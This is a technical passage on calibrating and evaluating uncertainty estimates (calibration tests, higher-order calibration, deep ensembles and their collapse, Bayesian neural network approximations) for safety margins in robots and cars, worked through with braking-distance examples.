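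One of the measures Wibbeke and colleagues recommend is the expected normalised calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by their predicted standard deviation and compares that with the root mean squared error in each bin. In the eight runs, the root mean squared error is 2.8 where the model predicted a standard deviation of 2, and 6.2 where it predicted 4. This comparison is useful because an engineer can see from it that the standard deviations need to be about one and a half times as large.

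### The right size and the right order

Many papers on uncertainty report only whether larger estimates go with larger errors, as the two benchmarks in the previous section did. The usual measure is the rank correlation between estimates and errors. Another is the AUROC, the standard score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Paplhám and colleagues explain that it equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Both measures depend only on the order of the uncertainty estimates. In the eight runs, for example, the rank correlation between standard deviation and absolute error is 0.33, and it stays at 0.33 when the standard deviations are divided by three.

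Using smaller standard deviations changes the decision. With β = 2, the original model gives run 7 a bound of 29, so the agent refuses it. With the smaller standard deviations, the bound is 23.7, so the agent accepts the run, which has a cost of 27. The rank correlation does not reflect this change.

A low rank correlation does not prove failure either, because the error of a single run depends on chance even when the predicted standard deviation is correct. If half of all runs had a standard deviation of 2 and half of 4, and the model predicted this exactly, the rank correlation in a large sample would still be only about 0.35. The rank correlation for the eight runs is close to that value, even though their predicted standard deviations are clearly too small.

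Correctly ranked uncertainty estimates are useful even when their values are wrong. An agent that can decline a tenth of its actions can use the ranking to decline the most uncertain tenth. If every estimate is too small by the same factor, one multiplier fitted on held-out data corrects the scale. Increasing β applies such a multiplier, and conformal prediction is a more careful way to choose it. But no single multiplier can fix estimates that are three times too small near obstacles and accurate everywhere else.

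### What an average can hide

On the test track, overall coverage was exactly 95% although every miss came from the wet bend. Misses can also cluster in conditions where only some of the predictions fail. Suppose a robot's 95% intervals cover the true value at 950 of 1,000 test steps, but all 50 misses are among the 80 steps beside an obstacle. Coverage beside the obstacle is then 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If the misses were spread evenly, about four would have fallen there.

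Every score described so far is an average over test cases, so none of them would reveal this by itself. The misses also occur where they are most likely to cause a collision, whereas prediction errors on open floor rarely cause one.

If training then produces a policy that spends 40% of its steps beside obstacles, the same model's overall coverage falls to 75%. Pion and Vazquez account for this dependence in their definition, which measures coverage relative to a stated distribution of inputs.

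Calibration can only be checked over a group of outcomes. A normal forecast gives some probability to every interval of values, as Pion and Vazquez point out, so a single outcome can never refute it. The evaluator therefore has to choose which cases to group together.

### Calibration within groups

One fix is to require calibration separately in each condition, such as beside obstacles, on wet floor or at high speed. Theorists call the strict version multicalibration. Its error is the largest calibration error among a fixed set of groups, which may overlap, after weighting each group's error by the group's size.

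*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how many samples a learner needs to bring multicalibration error down to ε. Without groups, about 1/ε² samples suffice, because a constant prediction of the average outcome is already calibrated. With a family of groups that may grow as ε shrinks, the learner needs about 1/ε³. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.05 takes 400 samples without groups and 8,000 with them, and an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 and a million. The proof of the larger requirement uses a simple case, with a single input variable and a probability that only rises with it.

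For a short, fixed list of groups, the number of samples needed still grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error, but the constant can be large. Ten overlapping groups can divide the inputs into as many as 1,024 cells, and the simple method estimates an average in each. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) shows that more samples are needed for quantities defined in several levels, such as a variance, which is defined using a mean. With k levels, a learner needs at least about 1/ε^(k+2) samples, which is 160,000 for two levels and an error of 0.05. This affects safety decisions because a safety margin is based on a standard deviation, which is the square root of a variance.

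These figures are for training a predictor that is calibrated within groups. Checking an existing model's calibration on one group takes less data, but still a lot. Measuring 95% coverage to within one percentage point, at two standard errors, takes about 1,900 independent cases. If the group is steps beside an obstacle and these make up 8% of test steps, the check needs about 24,000 steps in total, and more in practice because consecutive steps of one run resemble each other.

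Checking calibration within groups of cases also requires someone to choose the groups in advance. Metrics such as the normalised calibration error sort cases by the model's own standard deviation, so they would miss poor calibration near obstacles if the model predicts the same standard deviation there as in the open. An engineer who has thought of obstacles can test those cases separately, but errors from a danger nobody has thought of are averaged with the rest.

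### Why epistemic estimates are harder to score

These tests evaluate forecasts of the next outcome, including its noise. The margin in a constrained problem should include only epistemic uncertainty, which is much harder to test.

Training with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, pushes a predicted probability towards the true one. Several methods try to extend this to distributions over probabilities. The network outputs such a distribution, and training minimises the average loss over it.

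Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that training a learner on its average loss over a distribution of forecasts teaches false certainty. Suppose seven of ten attempts ended in a violation. A forecast of exactly 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.21 on those attempts. A learner that gives 0.6 and 0.8 equal probability, and is scored by averaging over both, gets 0.22. The extra 0.01 is the variance of its distribution, so training penalises any spread. The learner always scores best by putting all its probability on the observed frequency, whether that comes from ten attempts or ten thousand. Developers usually add a term that pulls the distribution towards uniform, so the amount of reported uncertainty depends on how heavily they weight that term.

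A better-designed loss does not solve the problem. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) studied two broad families of losses, for both categorical and numerical outcomes. Losses in one family are always lower for the belief that gave the observed outcome the higher average probability, which encourages learners to be too certain. Losses in the other family penalise sharp beliefs, so they can be lower for the belief that gave the outcome less probability, which encourages vagueness. Neither family rewards a learner for reporting its actual epistemic uncertainty in the way that proper scoring rules reward ordinary probabilities. The two families do not cover every possible loss, and the paper concludes that there "seems to be" no suitable one.

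For a yes/no question, the loss compares the learner's reported belief about the probability with a single outcome. The chance of that outcome depends only on the average probability under the learner's actual belief. So a learner that is sure the probability is 0.5 and a learner that thinks it is either 0 or 1, with equal chances, expect the same loss from any given report. No loss can make honesty the uniquely best choice for both. A loss that scores only the average probability can avoid penalizing honesty, but it gives the same score to every belief with that average.

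Epistemic uncertainty is hard to learn because of the data as much as the loss function. If each coin is flipped only once, a thousand fair coins produce about 500 heads, and so do a thousand coins of which half always land heads and half always land tails. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which then influences the size of the estimate.

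Hoarau proposes a test called epistemic calibration that needs only one outcome per input. It groups all inputs that received the same distribution over probabilities and requires the observed frequency in each group to equal that distribution's average. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because it separately checks forecasts that have the same average but different spreads. However, it doesn't check the size of the spread. If a model tripled all its spreads and left the averages alone, the groups would be the same and the test would give the same result. Hoarau also proves that in a model that passes, the spread contains no information about the outcome beyond what the average provides. The test can therefore expose a model whose averages are wrong where its spread is large, but it cannot certify the size of a safety margin.

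### Repeated outcomes

Two independent outcomes per situation help distinguish epistemic uncertainty from ambiguity in the situation itself. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of X-ray scans for which a model predicts a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly do not, and the model does not distinguish them. With one doctor's label per scan, the data look identical in both cases. With two independent labels per scan, ambiguous scans produce all four combinations equally often, while clear scans always produce two labels that agree.

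Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same predicted distribution over probabilities, the true probabilities follow that distribution. The epistemic estimate then equals how much the true probabilities vary among inputs the model cannot tell apart. Verifying the full definition would require knowing the true probabilities, so they relax it to use k outcomes per input and prove that the relaxed version approaches the full one at a rate of 1/√k. If uncertainty is measured by variance, two outcomes per input are enough.

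If a situation's true violation probability is p, the chance that two independent attempts both end in a violation is p², so the share of double violations estimates the average of p². Suppose a model gives 1,000 situations a violation probability of 0.5 with a spread of 0.1. The robot tries each one twice. Half of all attempts end in a violation, and in 340 situations both do. The variance of the true probabilities is then 0.34 − 0.5² = 0.09, which means a spread of 0.3. Unlike a rank correlation, this test shows that the model's spread is a third of what it should be.

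Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, work out how many pairs such a test needs. Their error measure adds the gap between the predicted and actual average of p to the same gap for p². In the example these are 0 and |0.26 − 0.34| = 0.08. Without some smoothing, the estimate may not improve with more pairs, so they add a little random noise to the model's outputs before grouping them. The error of the estimate then shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n pairs, and no method can beat that rate by more than logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration error shrinks at the same rate when noise is added in the same way, so obtaining pairs at all is a much bigger difficulty than obtaining enough of them. The pairs can also be used to correct the model, which in the example means replacing the spread of 0.1 with 0.3. The guarantee applies to the model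 with noise added, and on average over the test inputs.

For a cost, the same idea works by multiplying the errors of two independent runs. Suppose the true expected cost of an action is 22, the model predicts 18, and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 3. The squared error of one run averages 16 + 9 = 25, which mixes the model's error with the noise. The product of two runs' errors averages 16, the square of the model's error, because the independent noise cancels on average. Individual products vary widely and can be negative, but their average over many situations shows whether the epistemic variance in the margin is the right size. This average also captures any bias that all members of an ensemble share.

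### When repeats are available

An engineer can repeat a simulation as often as needed by restoring the same state, applying the same action and changing the random seed. If the simulator has no randomness, one run gives the true value, and plain interval coverage tests the epistemic estimate directly. Pion and Vazquez work in this noise-free setting. Tests in a simulator assess the model's uncertainty about the simulator and give no evidence about how much the simulator differs from real roads.

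In a laboratory, engineers can put a robot arm back and run the same motion again. This reset is never perfect, and what it holds fixed determines what the test counts as epistemic. For example, a car without a friction sensor stops on dry road but overshoots on ice. Two braking runs on the same patch within a minute will always agree, so the test attributes the uncertainty to something unknown but fixed, and the engineers learn that a sensor could help. If half the days are icy, two runs at the same spot in different weeks will agree only about half the time, so the test counts the same uncertainty as noise.

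Most situations in real operation never repeat exactly. A traffic situation does not recur with the same cars in the same positions, just as, in Ahdritz and colleagues' example, a health outcome occurs only once per patient. Engineers can pool similar situations, but that assumes the true cost changes little between them, which is uncertain where data are scarce. The actions whose uncertainty matters most are also too dangerous to repeat. A team can test its epistemic estimates on gentle braking in a car park, but it can test them on a near-collision at full speed only in simulation.

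## Ensembles of neural networks

An ensemble needs less mathematics than the other two estimators. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the standard recipe for deep networks in 2017, usually called a deep ensemble. Every member trains on the same data, and only the random choices in training differ. The method works when the networks make different errors, but they often share errors.

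### From random starts to a spread

A neural network starts with random weights. Training goes through the examples in small batches, in random order, and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the error. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, so two training runs end with different weights. The trained networks give nearly the same prediction on inputs where the training data determine the answer. On other inputs, their predictions can differ because the random starting weights can still affect the result.

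For M networks with predictions μ₁ to μ_M and average μ̄, the spread is

s = √( sum of (μₘ − μ̄)² ÷ (M − 1) ),

and the agent compares μ̄ + β s with its budget. Dividing by M − 1 corrects for the fact that a small group lies closer to its own average than to the average of all possible runs. The earlier examples divided by M for simplicity, which gives a slightly smaller number.

Each member requires a full training run, so ensembles of five or ten networks are common. With so few members, the spread of their predictions is a rough estimate of the spread in a very large ensemble. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of five networks' predictions is less than half the large-ensemble value about one time in eleven. For ten networks, this happens about one time in 75.

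### Whose variability the spread estimates

Classical statistics measures uncertainty by how much a result would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) applies this measure to ensembles. A repeat could change the random choices in training and also the data, for instance by using a different set of braking runs from the same track. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in the random choices, because they all train on the same data.

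Jain and Bates use the bootstrap to include variation from the training data. They retrain the network with a random weight on each training example, as a stand-in for collecting a new dataset. They prove that the mutual information between such networks approaches the value a full Bayesian calculation would give, provided that data is plentiful and some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true process exactly. For a yes/no event with true probability p, this value is roughly the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

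The bootstrap estimate has two parts, one from training randomness and one from the choice of data. Jain and Bates measured both on four classification tasks. For most tasks they trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted datasets. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, they trained four networks on each of four reweighted datasets. The first two columns of numbers are average ratios from their fits, and the last is calculated from those two.

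| Task | Data part ÷ training part | Deep ensemble ÷ training part | Deep ensemble ÷ whole estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Skin lesions, 900 training images | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

A deep ensemble recovers most of the uncertainty from training randomness but leaves out the part from the data. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because training randomness is the larger component. The loss is modest for a safety margin. Mutual information grows roughly with the variance, so these ratios correspond to a standard deviation 12% to 27% too small, which a slightly larger β would cover. The spread also overstates how much random starts affect the agent. It measures how far a single network lands from the average, but the agent acts on the average, which random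 starts disturb only about a third as much when there are ten networks.

The weak point of ensemble estimates is the assumption that some setting of the weights reproduces the true process. Jain and Bates concede that this assumption can look doubtful for deep networks. If it is false, every network can be wrong in the same direction, and retraining on the same data will not reveal the error.

### Errors that all members share

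Suppose a car brakes at a constant 5 metres per second squared, so from a speed of v metres per second it stops in v²/10 metres. Engineers have data from braking runs up to v = 10, where the car needs 10 metres to stop, and they train five networks on it. The graph of a ReLU network, a common type, consists of straight pieces joined at bends, and it continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. The true curve has a slope of 2 at v = 10. All five networks fit the data well, and beyond v = 10 they continue in straight lines with slopes of 1.9, 1.95, 2, 2.05 and 2.1.

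| Speed | True stopping distance | Average prediction | Spread | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.4 | 14 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 0.79 | 12.6 |

At v = 20 the networks predict 29 to 31 metres, and the true distance is about 13 standard deviations above their mean. With β = 2 the bound is 31.6 metres, so an agent with 35 metres of clear road would accept the manoeuvre and hit any obstacle at the end of it. Even β = 6.3, the illustrative value from the Gaussian process formula in the first section, raises the bound only to just under 35 metres. The error grows with the square of the distance beyond the data, while the spread grows only in proportion to that distance, so a β that suits one speed fails at a higher one. Using a thousand networks would estimate the spread more precisely but would not bring it near the error of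 about 10 metres. Test runs at speeds up to 10 would not reveal the problem, because the predictions there are excellent.

A simple identity describes the problem. For any group of predictions,

average squared error of the members = variance of the members + squared error of their average.

At v = 20 this gives 100.5 = 0.5 + 100, where the variance is computed by dividing by M. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) derives the same kind of split for the logarithmic loss used to train language models. It calls the part that disagreement captures "visible" and the remainder, which the members share, "invisible". In the braking example, half a percent of the error is visible.

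Members can also share errors inside the range of the data, and the error may then be counted as noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) demonstrate this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* with an artificial curve that swings rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is simple but noisy on the right. They trained ten networks, each of which predicts a mean and a noise variance. Because training penalized complexity, the networks smoothed over the swings on the left. The ensemble therefore overestimated the noise there and gave very little epistemic uncertainty.

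Training pushes a network's estimate of the noise variance towards its average squared error, which is the true noise variance plus the square of any systematic error. If all ten networks in an ensemble are wrong by 3 in the same direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each will estimate a noise variance of about 10. Their predictions will agree, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty will be small. The total uncertainty may look about right, but the safety margin includes only the epistemic part and so will not account for the error.

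Jiménez and colleagues also measured how much variation an ensemble misses, apart from shared error. They drew 20 new datasets from the same process, trained ten networks on each, and used the variation across all 200 networks as a reference. The deep ensemble underestimated this variation, as did the other methods they tried, including ensembles whose members each train on a resampled version of one dataset. They advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and to assess bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data would reveal the smoothed swings, but for the car at v = 20, only faster test runs or some knowledge of physics would help.

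### Ensemble collapse

In experiments, large networks often disagree less than small ones, an effect researchers call epistemic collapse. This is unexpected because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways, which should lead to more disagreement.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with a case where the cause is plain. Sort many networks into groups, treat the average of each group as a single model, and measure how much the groups disagree. With mutual information as the measure, the chain rule of information theory gives

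disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups.

Suppose half of a large population of networks predict a violation with certainty and the other half rule it out. The total disagreement is 1 bit however they are grouped. With random groups it divides as follows:

| Networks per group | Between groups (bits) | Within groups (bits) |
|---|---|---|
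| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Large groups of models have nearly the same average prediction, even when the models within each group disagree, so comparing only the averages makes almost nothing look uncertain. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like such a group. Each layer adds up the contributions of many units, and many image networks also average over positions in the picture. If the units act like many small models, then each member of an ensemble of wide networks is itself an ensemble, and comparing the members misses most of the disagreement within them.

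Kirsch first confirmed the arithmetic by training ten groups of small networks to fit a sine curve from four data points. As the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks each, the spread between the groups' predictions shrank, even far from the data. Groups of random forests, which average many decision trees, behaved the same way.

Kirsch also tested 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which he describes as Wide-ResNet-28-1 networks in the text but as ResNet-50 in a figure caption. He split them into 24 groups of one, 12 groups of two, and so on up to 2 groups of twelve, and showed them photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which contains none of the CIFAR-10 classes. As the groups grew, the mutual information on these images shrank, and the AUROC for detecting them slowly fell. Part of that fall is probably because larger groups also meant fewer groups, and mutual information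 calculated from two models is lower on average than from 24. The sine experiment avoids this by keeping ten groups throughout.

The more important test concerns single wide networks. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers, whose width he multiplied by up to 128. He compared the mutual information on new digits with that on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

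| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Accuracy on digits | AUROC for detecting clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 98.0% | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 98.5% | 0.842 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 98.5% | 0.848 |

Detection improved although the estimates shrank, because the value for digits fell to a quarter while the value for clothing only halved. Smaller estimates can make a fixed threshold unreliable. If an agent handed control to a person whenever mutual information exceeded 0.15, the average picture of clothing would trigger the handover with the narrow networks but not with the widest, even though the widest are better detectors. The smaller values do not reflect better knowledge, since no network in the experiment had learned anything about clothing.

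Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, had reported the same decline with width on MNIST and found worse behaviour on CIFAR-10. They varied network width and the number of training images. Epistemic uncertainty should be highest for large networks with little data, but their ten-network ensembles gave low values there. The larger networks were still slightly more accurate, so the problem did not show up in accuracy. When they used the estimates to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which is worse than chance, for large networks with little data and for small networks with plenty of data. In both cases, the unfamiliar house numbers tended to receive lower uncertainty than the CIFAR-10 images.

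Ensemble members can collapse to nearly the same function even when the models are not huge. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds this in independently trained networks that learn from linked data, such as readings from road sensors. Their predictions still agreed when the inputs shifted and the errors grew, and the ensemble improved the log score by less than 3%.

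A shrinking spread is not always a fault, however, because a model that makes smaller errors should report less uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 72 pairings of public language models on recent web text. By their fitted curves, a tenfold increase in size cuts the part of the error that shows up as disagreement by 24% to 37%, and the part that doesn't by 42% to 53%. Disagreement therefore covers a growing share of the error as language models grow. The estimate of the second part depends on how unpredictable text itself is, which nobody knows exactly, and for some plausible values the share grows only slightly. Together with the MNIST results, this suggests that the shrinkage is partly justified on data like the training data and much less so on inputs unlike it.

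It is still unclear whether internal averaging causes the collapse. Kirsch looked for the hidden disagreement by learning ten masks for a single wide MNIST network, each of which switched off a different part of it. The ten subnetworks had nearly as much mutual information as an ensemble of ten separately trained wide networks. But the procedure rewarded the masks for being different, so it may have created some of the disagreement. Kirsch says the results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it.

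### The argument from infinitely wide networks

Kirsch also appeals to neural tangent kernel theory, which describes training in the limit of infinite width. In his account, networks in this limit reach "identical predictive functions regardless of their random initialization", so their disagreement vanishes.

The formulas in He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, do not support this. For a very wide network fully trained with squared error, the prediction at a new input x is

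f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

Here X and Y are the training inputs and outputs, f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training, and Θ is a kernel that measures how far training on one input changes the prediction at another. In the limit, Θ is the same for every network, but f₀ differs between networks.

Suppose there is one training point with a measured value of 10, and Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ equals 0.5 for a new input. Before training, one network predicts 1 at the training point and 2 at the new input. After training, it predicts 2 + 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 6.5 at the new input. Another network predicts −1 at both points before training, and −1 + 0.5 × (10 + 1) = 4.5 at the new input afterward. Both trained networks predict exactly 10 at the training point, but they differ by 2 at the new input.

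Making a network wider does not average out the randomness that its starting weights add to its outputs. Engineers scale these weights so that the sum of many random contributions has about the same variance at any width, whereas a true average would shrink towards zero. This randomness therefore remains even at infinite width, unless they deliberately make the initial outputs very small.

Kirsch calls the connection with this theory speculative, and his experiments do not depend on it. The experiments used finite classifiers and logarithmic loss, which the formula does not cover. But the theory gives no reason to expect the spread among networks to fall to zero as they get wider.

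### Few members and confident predictions

The entropy formula itself is another cause of low epistemic values. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) study which pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values an ensemble of N members can produce. For a given low total uncertainty, the epistemic part is largest when N − 1 members assign probability 1 to the same outcome and the remaining member divides its probability between two outcomes. Christensen and colleagues prove this for two classes and conjecture it for more, with supporting simulations.

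The entropy of the wavering member is at most log 2, which is 1 bit, and the others have none. The average entropy, which the formula counts as aleatoric, is therefore at most log 2 / N along the edge of the reachable region. Suppose every member but one gives a violation a probability of zero:

| Remaining member's probability | 5 members: aleatoric / epistemic (bits) | 50 members: aleatoric / epistemic (bits) |
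|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.016 / 0.005 | 0.0016 / 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 0.094 / 0.048 | 0.0094 / 0.0114 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 / 0.72 | 0 / 0.14 |

In the top two rows, the five members' predictions have more aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty, even though no other five predictions with the same total uncertainty would have a larger epistemic part. For a yes/no event, aleatoric uncertainty is always the larger part when the five members' average predicted probability is below about 7%. With 50 members, this limit falls to about 0.1%. Violations are rare in most safety problems, so a small ensemble's average prediction will usually be below its limit. An agent that gathers data only when most of its uncertainty is epistemic would then never gather any, whatever the cause of the disagreement.

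The bound does not limit the epistemic value itself. In the bottom row, one member is certain of a violation and the others are certain there will be none, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. Confident predictions guarantee a low epistemic share only when they also nearly agree. The bound also applies to predicted probabilities, which have little room to differ when they are near zero. Members that predict a mean cost and a noise variance separately can disagree by any amount at any noise level.

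Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles of image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, holding back three classes as unfamiliar inputs. As the networks grew, accuracy and detection of unfamiliar inputs improved, but epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty both fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20% for the largest networks. More of the predictions also had close to zero uncertainty, where the bound applies. They present the bound as one contribution among others to the collapse of epistemic uncertainty. This seems right, since the bound limits the epistemic share but does not explain why larger networks become so confident on unfamiliar inputs.

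### Remedies and their limits

Adding members to an ensemble shrinks the region where the epistemic share must be low, and in these experiments it also improved detection. It also corrects a statistical bias, because mutual information calculated from a few members is too low on average. Christensen and colleagues estimate the missing amount with the jackknife, which leaves out each member in turn, measures how much the value falls, and extrapolates. After this correction, the average epistemic value stayed mostly flat as they added members, provided there were at least as many members as classes. Extra members therefore mainly improve the measurement of disagreement and leave the members' shared error unchanged.

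The members also need to be independent. Because full training runs are expensive, engineers often train one network part of the way and then let several copies continue separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the lost fraction of the spread follows

lost fraction ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

Ensemble members that share the first half of training lose about 63% of their spread, and sharing even the first 2.5% loses about 17%. The spread among copies that differ only in small add-on modules (LoRA adapters) was two to four times smaller than among copies that branched at the same point and continued training all their weights. Ensembles of robot models also often share parts between members, which a later section covers.

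Another method rewards the members for disagreeing during training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this, and disagreement increased at every model size. But the individual members became worse by nearly as much, so the ensemble gained little. The extra disagreement came mostly from errors that this reward had caused.

He and colleagues change the starting randomness instead. In the infinite-width limit, the spread left after training a standard ensemble is not the standard deviation of any Bayesian posterior, because the random starting function lacks part of the variance that the kernel Θ implies. They add the missing part by giving each member its own random function, which stays fixed during training. Training cancels this function's effect on predictions near the data but not far from it. At infinite width, each member is then an exact draw from a Gaussian process posterior, and they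 prove that the resulting predictions are more conservative than those of a standard ensemble. In their experiments, ordinary networks matched the exact posterior well where it could be calculated, and the method sometimes beat standard ensembles on unfamiliar inputs.

The method adds very little computation, but someone has to choose the size of the random functions. For the braking car with β = 2, the spread at v = 20 would have to be at least 5, more than six times the original. Runs below v = 10 contain no evidence for that figure. An engineer who chose random functions of this size would be making an assumption about how sharply stopping distance can change, just as the user of a Gaussian process does by choosing a kernel.

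Developers usually recalibrate a finished ensemble by applying a single factor to the combined prediction. *JUCAL* instead fits two constants to held-out data. One makes every member more or less confident, and the other stretches or shrinks each member's distance from the ensemble average. Choosing both to minimise the log score can reduce the estimated noise while increasing the disagreement between members. On text classification with fine-tuned language models, *JUCAL* improved the log score by up to 15% over existing calibration methods. On most datasets, five recalibrated models beat fifty uncalibrated ones. *CLEAR* applies the same idea to numerical predictions, which is the relevant case for costs.

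Stretching helps only where the members disagree. *JUCAL* notes that the second constant has little effect on inputs where the members almost agree, which is an advantage if they agree because they are right. For the car, the margin at β = 2 would need a stretch of 1.3 at v = 12 and 6.3 at v = 20. Neither number could be estimated from held-out runs up to v = 10.

Including a different kind of model in an ensemble can expose an error that its networks share. If the engineers replace the network with slope 2.1 by a fitted quadratic curve, which predicts 40 metres at v = 20, the average rises to 31.8 and the spread to 4.6. With β = 2 the bound becomes 41 metres, so the agent refuses to brake with only 35 metres of road. Jiménez and colleagues similarly recommend combining several uncertainty methods because each one misses different parts of the error. The quadratic curve works here because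 elementary physics suggests it, but the engineers may have no such formula for tyre grip on a wet bend.

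## Bayesian neural networks

Engineers building a Bayesian neural network state their assumptions about what happens beyond the data as a probability distribution over the network's weights, called the prior, and update it on the data with Bayes' rule. In an ensemble, those assumptions are implicit in the random starts and the training procedure. If the prior is right and the update is exact, the resulting uncertainty is correct on average. In practice, the prior is wrong and the update is approximate. More computing power makes the update more accurate but does not correct the prior.

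### From prior to prediction

The prior p(w) is the distribution over weights w before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed data D if the weights are w. Together they give the posterior,

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w),

which favours weights that were plausible beforehand and also fit the data. The prediction for a new input x is an average over the posterior:

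p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

In practice, a program approximates the integral over the weights by averaging predictions from sampled weights, and it uses the standard deviation of those predictions as the epistemic uncertainty estimate.

Suppose a linear model predicts part of the penalty for a bend from two readings, wheel speed and ground speed, and the weights on them have independent priors with variance 1. On dry track the readings always rise and fall together, so the data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. For an input of length 1 where the readings agree, the data might cut the variance of the prediction from 1 to 0.1. For an input of the same length where they move in opposite directions, as when the wheels lock on ice, the variance stays at 1. The standard deviation is 0.32 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a safety margin based on it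 widens for the unfamiliar input, as it should.

### What each approximation leaves out

A short formula gives the posterior of a linear model, but for a neural network engineers have to choose among several approximations.

| Method | What it computes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | The closest match to the posterior among distributions that treat every weight as an independent normal variable | All correlations between weights |
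| Monte Carlo dropout | Predictions of one trained network with random units switched off each time | All variation except units being on or off |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation | A normal distribution around the trained weights of the final layer, narrow where the loss rises steeply | Uncertainty in all earlier layers, and any other good solution |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | Weight settings collected while training continues with added noise | The correction step that removes sampling bias |
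| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Weight settings from a simulated particle that moves over the posterior, with the correction step | In theory nothing, given unlimited time |

Dropout became popular after *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interpreted it as approximate Bayesian inference, because engineers could then get uncertainty estimates from networks they had already trained. The last-layer method also takes little computation, but it can change results very little. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two networks that classify sleep stages in rodents. The method's accuracy and probability scores matched those of the single trained network to every reported digit, on both familiar and shifted data.

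### The gap between two clusters

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that two of these methods, mean-field inference and dropout, limit how uncertain a ReLU network with one hidden layer can be between two groups of data. Suppose a car has driven many laps at 5 metres per second and many at 15, but none in between. A good model should be unsure about 10. With mean-field inference, if the inputs are centred on zero, the variance at a point in the middle is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends. With dropout, it is at most the larger of the two. If the standard deviation is 0.5 at both ends, the middle can have at most 0.71 with mean-field inference and 0.5 with dropout, whatever the prior or the optimiser.

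The limits arise because the weights are independent. The output is the sum of the hidden units, each multiplied by its own weight. For the variance to be low at both ends and high in the middle, the errors of different weights must cancel near the data but not between them, and independent errors cannot cancel. With dropout, the variance is therefore a sum of terms that each curve upwards, so it can never be higher between two points than at both of them. Mean-field inference adds a term from the random weights of the first layer. That term need not curve upwards, but Foong and colleagues show that it is restricted enough for the looser limit to hold.

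The theorem does not apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both families can represent almost any pattern of variance, but training did not find those solutions in their experiments. They measured the standard deviation at 300 points along a line through two clusters of data and compared it with exact inference in an infinitely wide network. Both approximations were often about ten times overconfident between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them, and adding depth did not help. When they started training from a solution with the right variance, training moved away from it, which suggests that the objective is part of the cause.

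The error had practical consequences. On a ship propulsion dataset, the models chose 50 new examples to label, each time taking the one with the highest variance. The table shows held-out error for networks with one hidden layer.

| Method | Examples chosen by variance | Examples chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinite width | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 |
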